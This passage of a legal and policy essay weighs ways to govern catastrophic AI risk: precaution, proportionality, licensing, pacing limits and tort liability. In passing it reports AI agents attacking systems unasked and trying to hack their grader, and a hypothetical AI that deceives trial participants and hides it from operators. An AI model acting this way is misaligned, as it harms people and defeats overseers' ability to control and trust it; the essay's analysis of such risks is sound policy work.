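EU courts take a middle position. In 1998 the Court of Justice upheld a ban on exports of British beef during the BSE ("mad cow disease") crisis, ruling that EU institutions didn't have to wait until the danger was fully apparent. In Pfizer v Council (T-13/99), the Court of First Instance considered in 2002 how much evidence the institutions do need. The EU had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers used to make animals grow faster, because resistant bacteria might spread to people, although its own scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health.

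The court upheld the ban but ruled that a purely hypothetical risk would not have justified it. The institutions needed as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed, with enough evidence to support the claim of a risk, even if it didn't prove it. They could reject their committee's conclusion if they gave reasons of comparable scientific quality. How much risk the public should accept was a political decision. By this standard, tests showing that a model helps novices make a pathogen would probably justify a precaution, while a survey of researchers' guesses about extinction might not.

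In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the law professor Cass Sunstein objects to strong versions of the precautionary principle because precautions have risks of their own. Releasing an AI model might help terrorists, but withholding it might delay a vaccine, and a strong version would seem to forbid both. He thinks people overlook this because they notice some dangers and ignore others. His objection is convincing against strong versions as a general rule, but a government can still have good reason to think one of the dangers is much worse.

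Sunstein accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes. When regulators can't assign probabilities, he thinks they may reasonably guard against the worst outcome if they consider the precaution's costs and the new risks it creates. This resembles maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But a regulator who followed maximin strictly would, oddly, reject the safeguard, because the worst outcome is a $10 trillion loss with or without it, and buying it costs another $500 million. The rule works better for precautions that remove a danger completely, such as never training the model. Most precautions that AI developers offer give only partial protection, and judging those requires at least a rough idea of the probability of catastrophe.

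Safety researchers and AI companies still apply the burden of proof that precautionary lawyers use, which allows precautions without proof of danger. OpenAI, for example, paused some work on Astra without such proof.

### Proportionality, step by step

European courts use proportionality to decide whether a government has restricted a right too much. The government must first identify a legitimate aim. The court then considers suitability (whether the measure helps achieve the aim), necessity (whether a less restrictive measure would work as well) and balance (whether the burden is excessive compared with the benefit). Suppose a law makes the $500 million safeguard compulsory and a developer challenges it.

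The safeguard is suitable if the government can show that it makes a disaster less likely. It doesn't have to prevent every disaster.

For the necessity test, suppose the developer proposes a $100 million alternative that reduces the risk by 40 percent. Its expected benefit is $400 million, or $300 million more than its cost, whereas the original safeguard only breaks even, so cost-benefit analysis clearly favours the alternative. But the original still passes the necessity test because the alternative is less effective. Any objection to paying another $400 million for a small improvement is considered only at the final step.

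Under the proportionality test, the judge has to balance a cost that the developer can prove from its accounts against a reduction of 1 in 20,000 in the annual chance of disaster. The test has no agreed way to convert one into the other. Multiplying the probability of disaster by the loss would be cost-benefit analysis, but a judge who considered only the size of the loss could approve almost any restriction.

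The test comes largely from German law, where courts developed it to control the police, and it still works best when the state acts against a particular person. After the September 11 attacks, German police searched the personal data of millions of people for possible terrorists. A student challenged the search, and in 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that a general threat of terrorism wasn't enough to justify it; the police needed facts that pointed to a concrete danger. This standard sensibly protects a student from the police, but a regulator held to it might have to wait for evidence of a particular attack before acting on a dangerous model.

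Posner blames his own profession for this sort of caution. The abstract of his chapter *How to reduce the catastrophic risks* describes the law as "making little contribution" to controlling these risks, and adds that lawyers may even be making catastrophe more likely by exaggerating how much strong action against terrorism harms civil liberties. He may be right about some cases, but he would need to show that the searches lawyers opposed would have prevented attacks.

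The German court had considered a small chance of a vast loss much earlier, in a 1978 case about a fast-breeder nuclear reactor at Kalkar. It held that the public had to accept whatever risk remained once the best available science had practically ruled out serious damage, and it left the decision whether to use nuclear power to parliament. A court that can't weigh a tiny probability may reasonably leave the decision to elected politicians, but then people who fear the reactor get little protection from their rights.

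Companies can also use the proportionality test, which was designed to protect individuals from a powerful state. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business, so the court would examine the burden on the developer. It would consider the people who might die only as part of the government's argument about the public interest. The test could therefore protect a powerful company from a rule meant to save lives.

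EU courts give companies much weaker protection than this suggests. On complex technical questions, they usually reject a measure only if it is manifestly inappropriate. Pfizer argued that the antibiotic ban was disproportionate and lost, because protecting public health could justify even serious economic harm. The test may be more useful to individuals affected by an AI safety rule, such as a researcher who would need a licence to study an open model or a user whose private conversations a safeguard would scan.

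### Risks that no agency examines

Judges and officials usually apply these rules to something a government has done or plans to do, but Livermore argues that catastrophes are much more likely to result from a failure to act. American agencies choose which problems to work on mainly for legal and political reasons. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews an agency's estimate of a rule's costs and benefits only after the agency proposes the rule. If no agency proposes the $500 million safeguard, nobody has to calculate whether it is worthwhile, even if the true annual chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000.

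The courts don't fill this gap. They often strike down agencies' rules, but they are very deferential when an agency refuses to make one. Someone worried about a neglected risk can petition an agency for a rule and sue if it refuses. This approach led to an important Supreme Court victory on greenhouse gases, but such victories are rare.

Livermore gives several reasons why agencies neglect catastrophic risks. When he wrote in 2022, no agency had taken the lead on advanced AI. Many of the people at risk live abroad or haven't been born, so they can't vote. People also tend to ignore small annual probabilities, even though a 1-in-10,000 annual chance adds up to about 1 percent over a century.

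He proposes that the president order a government-wide review led by OIRA. Each agency would submit a plan for identifying catastrophic risks within its responsibilities, the public would comment, and a working group would recommend reforms within 300 days. These could include new laws and research funding as well as regulations. The review would use an outcome-centred method, but it would also let the public object and make it clearer which agency had failed to act.

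OIRA has occasionally pushed agencies to act. Under George W. Bush, it sent them about a dozen public "prompt letters", one of which urged the Food and Drug Administration to go ahead with trans fat labels. Under Barack Obama, when Sunstein ran the office, agencies reviewed their existing rules and found several hundred changes expected to save billions of dollars. Livermore admits that such exercises may take staff away from better projects, and that OIRA would need more money.

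His draft order defines catastrophic risks as those that "threaten the continued viability of the national community". An AI-assisted attack that killed 5,000 Americans would be far above the threshold in California's SB 53, but it probably wouldn't meet this definition. The review could therefore miss some disasters that AI companies' own policies are supposed to prevent.

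## Government permission before a model is released

American agencies can ignore a catastrophic risk for years, as Livermore complains, because nothing requires them to examine it. A licensing law would require it by forbidding developers to release a frontier model until the government approves. The alternative is to let developers release models without permission and make them pay for any harm. The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) gives four considerations for choosing between the two: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes the harm could pay for it, whether that party might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

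### Shavell's considerations applied to frontier AI

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, so it works best when the company understands the danger better than the government does. AI developers usually know more about their own models, which favours liability, but their advantage is smaller than in most industries. A developer often learns what a model can do only by testing it, and may miss some capabilities. Intelligence agencies probably know more than any AI company about who is trying to build biological weapons.

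Developers' limited ability to pay, by contrast, strongly favors government permission over liability. The safeguard in the earlier example costs $500 million a year and halves a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of a $10 trillion loss, which saves society an average of $500 million a year. But a developer worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $50 million a year, and the safeguard saves it $25 million. If liability were its only motive, it would spend no more than $25 million a year on the safeguard.

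The developer's chance of escaping liability makes this worse. Victims of an AI-assisted attack would have to show which model the attacker used and what difference it made. If the victims had a one-in-five chance of winning, the safeguard would be worth only $5 million to the developer. After the worst disasters, there might be no working courts to hear their case.

Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because courts act only when somebody sues, whereas a regulator has to examine safe products as well as dangerous ones. The difference matters little for frontier AI because there are so few developers. An agency that cost $200 million a year would pay for itself if it cut the expected loss in the example by a fifth.

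Shavell's framework supports requiring permission for frontier models, mainly because no developer could pay for a catastrophe. It is less clear about the software that refuses someone a benefit. The agency can afford to pay damages, and examining thousands of such systems in advance would be expensive, but the person refused may never find out that she has a claim.

Governments can use both regulation and liability. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell shows that regulation falls short when the regulator lacks knowledge, that liability falls short when companies can't pay or nobody sues, and that using both is generally better. Some scholars would still make liability the main tool for frontier AI, with larger damages and compulsory insurance.

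### From application to appeal

No American agency licenses frontier models, but existing proposals and older licensing systems suggest how one might. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) was the most influential early proposal. Its 24 authors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

A law requiring permission before release must first specify which models it covers. Anderljung and colleagues suggest starting with a threshold based on the computing power used in training, which a developer knows in advance. They admit that their definition of a frontier model isn't precise enough for a statute, and that better data or algorithms could produce a dangerous model below the threshold.

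A developer above the threshold would apply for a licence to release the model widely, much as a drug company applies to sell a medicine. It might also need a licence to develop the model, because thieves can steal a model before its release and staff may use it internally for months. To get a development licence, the company might have to show that its security is good enough and that it assesses the risks before each large training run. Licences this early are less common, but experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate, and most people who handle the most dangerous pathogens have to register with the government and accept inspections.

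Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in June 2026 that a qualified third party should test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. According to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

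The regulator can then approve the release, refuse it or attach conditions, such as requiring the company to keep the model on its own servers and filter what users ask. After release, the company has to report serious incidents. If anyone discovers a new dangerous ability in the model, the company has to repeat the risk assessment and change the safeguards to match.

A regulator can also withdraw a licence. American agencies must normally give the holder written notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but they can skip this if the holder broke the rules deliberately or public safety requires it. An agency can act quickly, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did when it grounded the Boeing 737 Max three days after the aircraft's second fatal crash, in March 2019. But it could not recall an open model that thousands of people had already downloaded, because nobody would control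 all the copies. A regulator therefore has good reason to be stricter before an open release.

Finally, a company that is refused permission can appeal to a court, which can overturn an arbitrary decision. Someone who thinks the agency has approved a dangerous model would usually lack the injury needed to sue. Courts would therefore correct overly strict refusals much more often than overly lax approvals, and an agency that wanted to avoid losing in court would learn to favor approval.

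### What the applicant has to prove

Anderljung and colleagues want licences to protect public safety. In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023), the law professors Malgieri and Pasquale argue for them because lawsuits and fines have done too little for people whose rights AI has violated. Litigation takes years, companies have far more resources than the authorities that supervise them, and they can treat a small fine as a business expense. Both proposals would require licences, but applicants would have to provide very different evidence under each.

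| | Licence for public safety | Licence for fundamental rights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systems covered | General-purpose models that could have very dangerous abilities | Systems used in areas such as hiring, education, public benefits, policing and migration |
| What the applicant must show | It has assessed the risks, let outsiders test the model and matched the safeguards to the results | The system is secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate and correctable |
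| Who sees the evidence | The regulator, which keeps sensitive details to a small number of staff | The public, at least in summary |

The two licensing proposals would treat Takaful differently. Jordan's government would need no licence under the public-safety proposal, because a formula with 57 indicators can't help anyone make a weapon. Malgieri and Pasquale suggest starting with the most troubling practices of the largest companies, and requiring proof of fairness and accuracy once a system affects more than a million people. More than 400,000 households applied to Takaful in half a year, so it almost certainly affects that many people and would be covered if the rule applied to governments too. Before using the formula, Jordan would then have to explain why it leaves foreign spouses and children out of a household.

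By contrast, a chatbot that gave excellent advice on making pathogens would probably fail the public-safety tests. But it could be accurate and free of discrimination, and it wouldn't obviously belong to any of the areas on Malgieri and Pasquale's list, which they take from a draft of the EU's AI Act.

Both proposals put the burden of proof on the applicant, but Malgieri and Pasquale's *From Transparency to Justification* (2022) goes further. It proposes a "presumption of unlawfulness" for high-risk models. The developer would have to justify the system's purpose as well as its safety, which partly addresses Kaminski's complaint that risk regulation assumes a technology will be used. A public authority would also make the decision, whereas companies often carry out the EU's conformity assessment themselves.

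Malgieri and Pasquale argue that acting late can hurt the people a regulator is trying to protect. In 2023 Italy's data-protection authority blocked Replika, an AI companion, and then ChatGPT, which distressed some users who had come to depend on them. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right to act, but that a check before release would have spared it the choice between leaving a harmful product available and distressing its users. This is a good argument for deciding early, but it also counts against their proposal to let an agency withdraw licences, because the agency would face the same choice.

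Some campaigners want one licensing system to serve both approaches. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, written with the youth group Encode Justice, supports federal licences for general-purpose AI and for high-risk uses of narrower systems, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. It builds on a plan by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. A single agency would need both biologists and discrimination lawyers, and would have to decide whose work came first when money was short. Congress would therefore have to settle the disagreement between the two approaches when it set the agency's budget.

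### Objections to licensing

Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information they need. Anthropic therefore first supported laws that only required companies to disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents. He changed his mind after the unusual hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model showed in 2026 that the danger was real. Anderljung and colleagues had also urged caution in 2023, warning that hasty rules could lock in bad standards. They thought licences would be excessive for the models of the time.

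A regulator doesn't have to know more than the company, though, if the company has the burden of proof. The regulator only has to know enough to recognise a weak case, and it can refuse permission when the company withholds evidence. This works well for hacking or pathogens, where experts can test what a model does. It works less well for loss of control. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable of great harm is safe. If so, neither the company nor the regulator can reliably tell whether such a model is safe.

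Westover expects the companies to win that argument because there will be strong pressure to keep going. They would then continue to take the same risks, "but now with a stamp of approval". Aviation, which many supporters of licensing hold up as a model, gives some reason to agree with him. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 Max, and 346 people died in the plane's two crashes.

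But applicants fix problems in order to pass, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that the checks are useless. SecureBio's testers had no power to block GPT-6.2 Astra, but OpenAI still replaced the version that had refused so few hazardous requests. A list of what companies changed between applying and getting approval would be better evidence. Westover's objection is most convincing where the regulator has to judge a long argument and can't measure anything directly.

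Licensing may also favour the biggest companies. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), which sets out a detailed scheme for approving frontier models, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told the Senate that his company supported licensing requirements. If an application cost $20 million (an invented figure), OpenAI could easily pay it, but a new competitor might give up. Anderljung and colleagues would offer smaller developers subsidies, and a high computing threshold would exempt most of them. The companies' support is a reason to read the details carefully, but it is a weak argument against licensing, because without licensing the same companies decide for themselves whether their models are safe.

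Capture by politicians may be the greater danger, because a government that can block a release could threaten a developer that had annoyed it. Amodei would limit the power to block releases to the four dangers he identifies, and would add protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Advocates of the accountability-centred approach have long demanded the same protections for welfare claimants: notice, reasons and an independent appeal.

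They also take time, which AI developers have little of. Amodei says a drug usually takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, while SecureBio and the other outside testers had GPT-6.2 Astra for about three weeks. If the process for models were that slow, a model would be obsolete before anyone could use it. Congress could set a deadline of, say, 60 days, but it would then have to decide what happens if the agency misses it. If the model can be released anyway, an overworked agency will approve dangerous models by accident, and if it can't, the agency can block a model without ever giving a reason.

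American developers could also argue that requiring a licence to release software amounts to requiring a licence to speak. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges accepted a similar argument from Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption code without an export licence, but the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court ruled that the censor must bear the burden of proof and go to court quickly. A presumption that a model is unlawful puts the burden of proof on the developer instead.

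The government's best reply is that it is regulating what the software does. In 2001 another appeals court agreed that a program for decrypting DVDs was partly speech, but still let a judge order a website to remove it because the order targeted what the program did. That reasoning fits a model that breaks into computers by itself better than one that explains how to grow a virus, where the danger lies in the words. A law would probably be easier to defend if it restricted only unfiltered access and let a company keep its model on its own servers with filters.

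### Congress in the autumn of 2026

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would give developers of the most capable models a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that companies would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators were also considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof of the precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

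The Senate draft would let the government veto a model's release, but unlike a licensing law, it would allow the release if the government did nothing. It would therefore depend much more than a licensing law would on how quickly officials could spot a dangerous model, and the senators were still arguing about who should run the tests. The draft's duty of care comes from negligence law, but an official would enforce it before anyone was hurt.

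Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a stricter framework on October 7. It says that covered models should not be released until an independent audit confirms that they meet federal standards (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write the standards, which would cover cyberattacks, weapons, loss of human control and AI agents that escape from secure testing environments.

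Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes an aide who thought testing for biological or nuclear weapons might need national-security experts, while outside testers might be better at finding models that deceive their operators. This division of labour is sensible and weakens the objection that regulators know too little. The framework also calls for human oversight of "consequential" decisions about people, so it draws on both approaches. It gives much less detail on enforcement. The aide said later discussions would settle this and that penalties could be civil or criminal.

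On the same day, a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Together, the two plans would come close to the combination Shavell recommends.

The Senate draft could undermine that combination, because it would override state AI laws. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary on Cantwell's framework, that a federal law must override state laws to spare companies the cost of complying with different rules in each state. He has a point about testing, since fifty different safety tests for one model would be wasteful. But if Congress also blocked injury claims under state law, as it did for some medical devices, victims would have to rely on a regulator that might fail.

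None of these plans was close to becoming law. The Senate negotiators had published no text by mid-September. Cantwell, who wasn't part of their talks, had a framework but no legislative text. Bills lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. Because Democrats won both houses in November, Cantwell may well return as chair of the committee, and Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz, two of the three senators running the talks, will lose control of the agenda. A bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and the White House has preferred voluntary standards.

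### Limits on the speed of development

A licence requirement for releasing models does not cover a dangerous model that a company keeps for itself. This gap worried many people inside the industry in 2026, because AI was doing a growing share of the work of building better AI. In July more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "pace" automated AI development.

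The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded in August with a list of ideas for American regulation. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define pacing as controlling when developers reach a given level of capability. They had spent less than a week on the proposals and called them tentative.

Amodei endorsed slower development in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he described an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the "grader" scoring their work. The incident did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. The mention of a grader suggests that OpenAI was still training or testing the agents, and a licence for public release wouldn't cover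 that stage.

Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in each company, coordinating limits among companies in democracies, and then seeking agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic has since started working with embedded evaluators. An agreement among competitors to slow down may be illegal, so he said some kinds of coordination would need government support.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to letting the industry regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on everyone's speed could help the company in front. Amodei partly met this objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, by outlining a law. It would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, but he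 still opposed a pause. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) called the outline a step in the right direction, but wanted to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China.

In the most specific plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean propose that regulators cap the share of computing power that companies use for research on greater capabilities. Companies would disclose how they divide their computing power between customers, safety work and capabilities research, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In their illustration, the share for capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 percent, and most of the difference goes to customers. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself very quickly,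 by a year. They think this probably wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want the year used to prepare stronger rules.

A cap like this avoids Westover's main objection to safety cases, because nobody has to decide whether a particular model is safe. But the auditor has to tell safety research from capabilities research. Gan notes that this is hard, and that real safety research can also make models more capable. A company close to its limit would have a strong incentive to relabel capabilities research as safety research.

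Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, writes that nobody has settled what pacing means or how to enforce it, but expects governments to try it anyway, perhaps in a badly designed form. A cap on computing would be predictable, which companies and their lawyers usually want from a law, but it would restrict careful and reckless developers equally. A company could appeal by arguing that the auditor had misclassified its research, but proving that its models were safe would not help its case.

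## How lawsuits after harm could deter catastrophic risk

American AI developers don't need a licence to release a model, but people injured by one can already sue under state tort law. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, explains to developers and policymakers what such a lawsuit could involve. The prospect of paying for injuries gives a company a reason to prevent them. As Shavell's framework predicts, that reason weakens once the harm exceeds what the company could pay. Lawyers disagree about whether better tort rules could fix this.

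### A claim from duty to collection

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a company that releases a powerful model without checking carefully for misuse or adding reasonably effective safeguards. Within months, a criminal uses it to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. They think a court could plausibly hold the developer liable. If the worm instead shut down power grids and did $1 trillion of damage, the victims would have to get through the same stages of a lawsuit, and most would be harder.

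A claimant first has to show that the developer owed her a duty of care. Everyone owes this duty to people whose bodies or property they foreseeably put at risk, so a hospital with wrecked equipment would probably qualify. Negligence law rarely covers purely financial losses, so a shop that lost only a month's sales probably wouldn't. Judges can also deny a duty because a disaster harmed so many people that the liability would be too large. During New York's 1977 blackout, a 77-year-old tenant fell on the dark stairs of his building. The state's highest court refused to let him sue the electricity company, partly to limit its liability.

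The claimant then has to show a breach, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care. RAND warns that developers may greatly increase their exposure to liability if they don't follow the industry's leading safety practices. A developer that does follow them has a good defence, even if the whole industry's safeguards are inadequate. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares the developer to a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. The court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether he needed such a large car. Weil likewise expects courts to examine how a developer tested its model, but not whether it should have built the model.

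Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale, thinks Weil underestimates negligence law. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he cites a 2014 ruling by Pennsylvania's supreme court that a company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. A court could treat the release of a dangerous model the same way. He is probably right if the developer knew of the danger. If nobody had measured it, the claimant would need experts to say what a careful company would have discovered. Many of the people best qualified to testify used to work for AI companies, and some probably still own shares in them.

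Causation may be the hardest stage. The claimant has to show that the developer's carelessness caused the harm, not just that the attacker used the model, for example by showing that proper testing would have led to a safeguard that stopped this attacker. If the model ran on the developer's own servers, there may be logs of what the attacker asked. An open model leaves no such record, so the fear of being sued can encourage developers to choose open release, which is riskier.

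Courts sometimes relax these rules when the rules would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. In 1980 California's supreme court let women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken seek damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share, because the women couldn't tell which company had made the pills. Victims who couldn't tell which of several AI models an attacker had used might ask for the same treatment.

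The attacker's crime is another obstacle, because unforeseeable misuse by a third party usually ends the developer's liability. AI companies would struggle to argue that misuse was unforeseeable after publishing so many warnings about it. But courts have sometimes protected businesses from liability even for foreseeable misuse. They have ruled, for example, that car dealers don't have to check whether customers have driving licences. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect that states could disagree about AI developers' liability, as they have about gun manufacturers' liability.

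A claimant who proves all this can recover damages only if the developer has the money. A company worth $500 billion could pay at most half of a $1 trillion loss, and its value would probably collapse after the attack. In Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, which is 1 percent of that loss. The case could also take years. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer expecting a ruinous judgment might take bigger risks in the meantime, because only a huge commercial success could save it.

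### Weil's near-miss damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes that courts apply strict liability to training and deploying advanced AI, as they do to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Developers would have to carry insurance, and the required amount would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. If a model did limited harm in a way that suggested it could easily have caused a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for that risk.

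Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) gives the example of an AI system that can't recruit enough people honestly for a clinical trial it is running, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its operators. The drug harms 100 participants, who each lose $100,000. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion (0.002 × $1 trillion). Each participant therefore receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. The developer pays $2.01 billion in total, which a large company could survive.

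These awards make the developer bear the whole risk only if such a deployment always leads to a successful lawsuit. If the chance of a successful lawsuit were 10 percent, the developer would expect to pay about $200 million in punitive damages for a $2 billion risk. For the expected damages to match the risk, each participant would have to receive $200 million. The total would be $20 billion, twice what Weil thinks an insurer would cover.

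Weil therefore accepts that near misses have to be much more common than catastrophes. If there are 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, courts can spread the cost of the catastrophe over 1,000 awards. If each award is limited to $10 billion, punitive damages could account for a $10 trillion loss. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, they could account for $100 billion.

### Should lawsuits or regulators come first?

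Weil was replying to van der Merwe and colleagues, who had argued three months earlier that tort law should mainly fill gaps until regulation arrived. If they had to choose between the two, they would choose regulation. Tort law develops slowly because most claims settle before judgment, and it can't do much about harms such as election interference. It also relies on companies to judge their own risks correctly. The company most likely to release a dangerous model may be the one that most underestimates the danger, a problem known as the winner's curse.

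They still want tort law to apply once regulations are in place. A jury can consider a precaution that no regulator thought to require, and companies would find it harder to influence courts in fifty states than a single agency.

Weil answers that regulators also have to estimate the risk, and earlier, before a failure has revealed anything about the system. Regulation can spread precautions people already understand, but nobody knows how to make very capable AI safe. A developer that has to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to look for new precautions, or to wait until someone finds them. He agrees that judges would move too slowly, so he wants legislatures to announce the new rules in advance. He relies on insurers to correct developers who are too optimistic.

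Weil is right that regulators can't avoid judging the risk, but they can refuse permission because a company has failed to show that its model is safe, whereas Weil's jury has to quantify the danger. In September 2024, Ramakrishnan wrote in the Wall Street Journal that detailed rules might be premature and that lawmakers should build on tort law. By 2026 he thought that dangerous capabilities were emerging and that regulation before harm was urgent.

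### Where near-miss damages could fail

Near misses happen, and the Hugging Face incident was arguably one, but the systems that most worry many safety researchers would produce few. A deceptive system that understood its situation might behave well until it could do something much more ambitious than enrolling enough people in a clinical trial. Weil concedes that if near misses turn out to be unlikely, governments may need to approve models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines.

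A developer could also prevent the small failures without making a catastrophe less likely. It might train its system never to deceive trial participants, which would end the lawsuits but leave the system just as likely to deceive its operators about something else. In Filan's interview, Weil proposes higher punitive damages where the precautions that prevent the small harm would also reduce the large risk. That is sensible, but the jury would also have to estimate how much those precautions reduce the large risk. An economic model by Chen et al. supports the worry that developers could fix the small failures and leave the large risk in place. In the model, well-designed liability can produce the right amount of research into reducing AI's general risk. But when developers can direct research specifically at extreme risks, liability can't be fully efficient, and regulation can do better.

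The award depends heavily on the jury's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. If the jury puts it at 0.02 percent instead of 0.2 percent, each participant gets $2 million instead of $20 million. Weil expects each side to bring experts, and argues that errors do little harm if they aren't systematically too high or too low, because companies respond to the average award they expect. But there is good reason to expect systematic error. People tend to overestimate how predictable an event was once they know it happened, and the magistrate judges who struggled with the barrel problem made this mistake too. Jurors who had just met 100 injured people would probably do the same.

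American law would also have to change. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which a claimant often couldn't prove. A legislature could drop that requirement, but it couldn't override the constitutional limits the Supreme Court has drawn from due process. In 2003 the court said few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Weil's award is 200 times the compensation. If the award were nine times the compensation, the participants would share $90 million, less than 5 percent of the expected loss.

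A 1993 Supreme Court decision gives Weil some support. The court upheld $10 million in punitive damages in a case where compensation was only $19,000, and several justices considered the harm that the defendant's scheme could have done. But that defendant had acted in bad faith, and in 2007 the court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case. Nearly everyone threatened by the catastrophe Weil has in mind would be outside the case, although he could reply that the developer is paying for a risk and that nobody else has been injured yet.

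### Strict liability and the threat of bankruptcy

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability can make a developer less careful than a negligence rule would when paying for the harm would bankrupt the developer. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets has a 2 percent chance of causing a $200 billion disaster if it has no safety programme. It can choose among three programmes, and the last two columns of the table show what each would cost the developer and society under strict liability.

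| Safety programme | Price | Remaining chance of disaster | Developer's price plus expected loss | Price plus expected harm to society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | $10 million | 1 percent | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5 percent | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1 percent | $205 million | $400 million |

The developer can't lose more than its $5 billion, so it does best with the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is much better for society. Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule would give the developer a significant incentive to choose one of the better programmes, because a careful developer may escape liability altogether. This works for the advanced programme if a court accepts it as reasonable care, because the developer would then pay $50 million and owe no damages, which is less than $60 million.

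But under Hand's formula, the court should require the comprehensive programme, because an extra $150 million would prevent $800 million of expected harm. The developer would then have to spend $200 million to avoid liability, and would do better to buy the basic programme and risk bankruptcy. In this example, negligence improves on strict liability only if the court requires less than the formula does. A developer this small would need to face some cost before the disaster to have a reason to buy the comprehensive programme.

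Ramakrishnan's other objection is that strict liability would discourage developers from providing useful help. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into cryptocurrency wallets. It would be odd to make the developer pay for the thefts. Weil would reward the benefits of AI with subsidies, but a general subsidy wouldn't change the developer's incentive to refuse any question whose answer might be misused. The objection is convincing for programming lessons but much weaker for detailed help with pathogens, which few people have a good reason to want.

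The fear of lawsuits can also discourage a company from looking for problems. If it tests for a danger and finds one, its records may help claimants prove causation and win punitive damages. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate, and personal liability after a catastrophe for directors who hadn't hired outside evaluators, but he doubts that this would be enough. The risk that companies will avoid testing is a strong argument against relying mainly on lawsuits, because outsiders get much of what they know about frontier models from the companies that build them.

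### Insurance as private regulation

An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to prevent one. It can charge careless developers more, inspect their work and refuse coverage until they fix a problem. Developers also have to pay the premium now, whereas a lawsuit may never come, so even a developer convinced that its model is safe has to take the insurer's doubts seriously.

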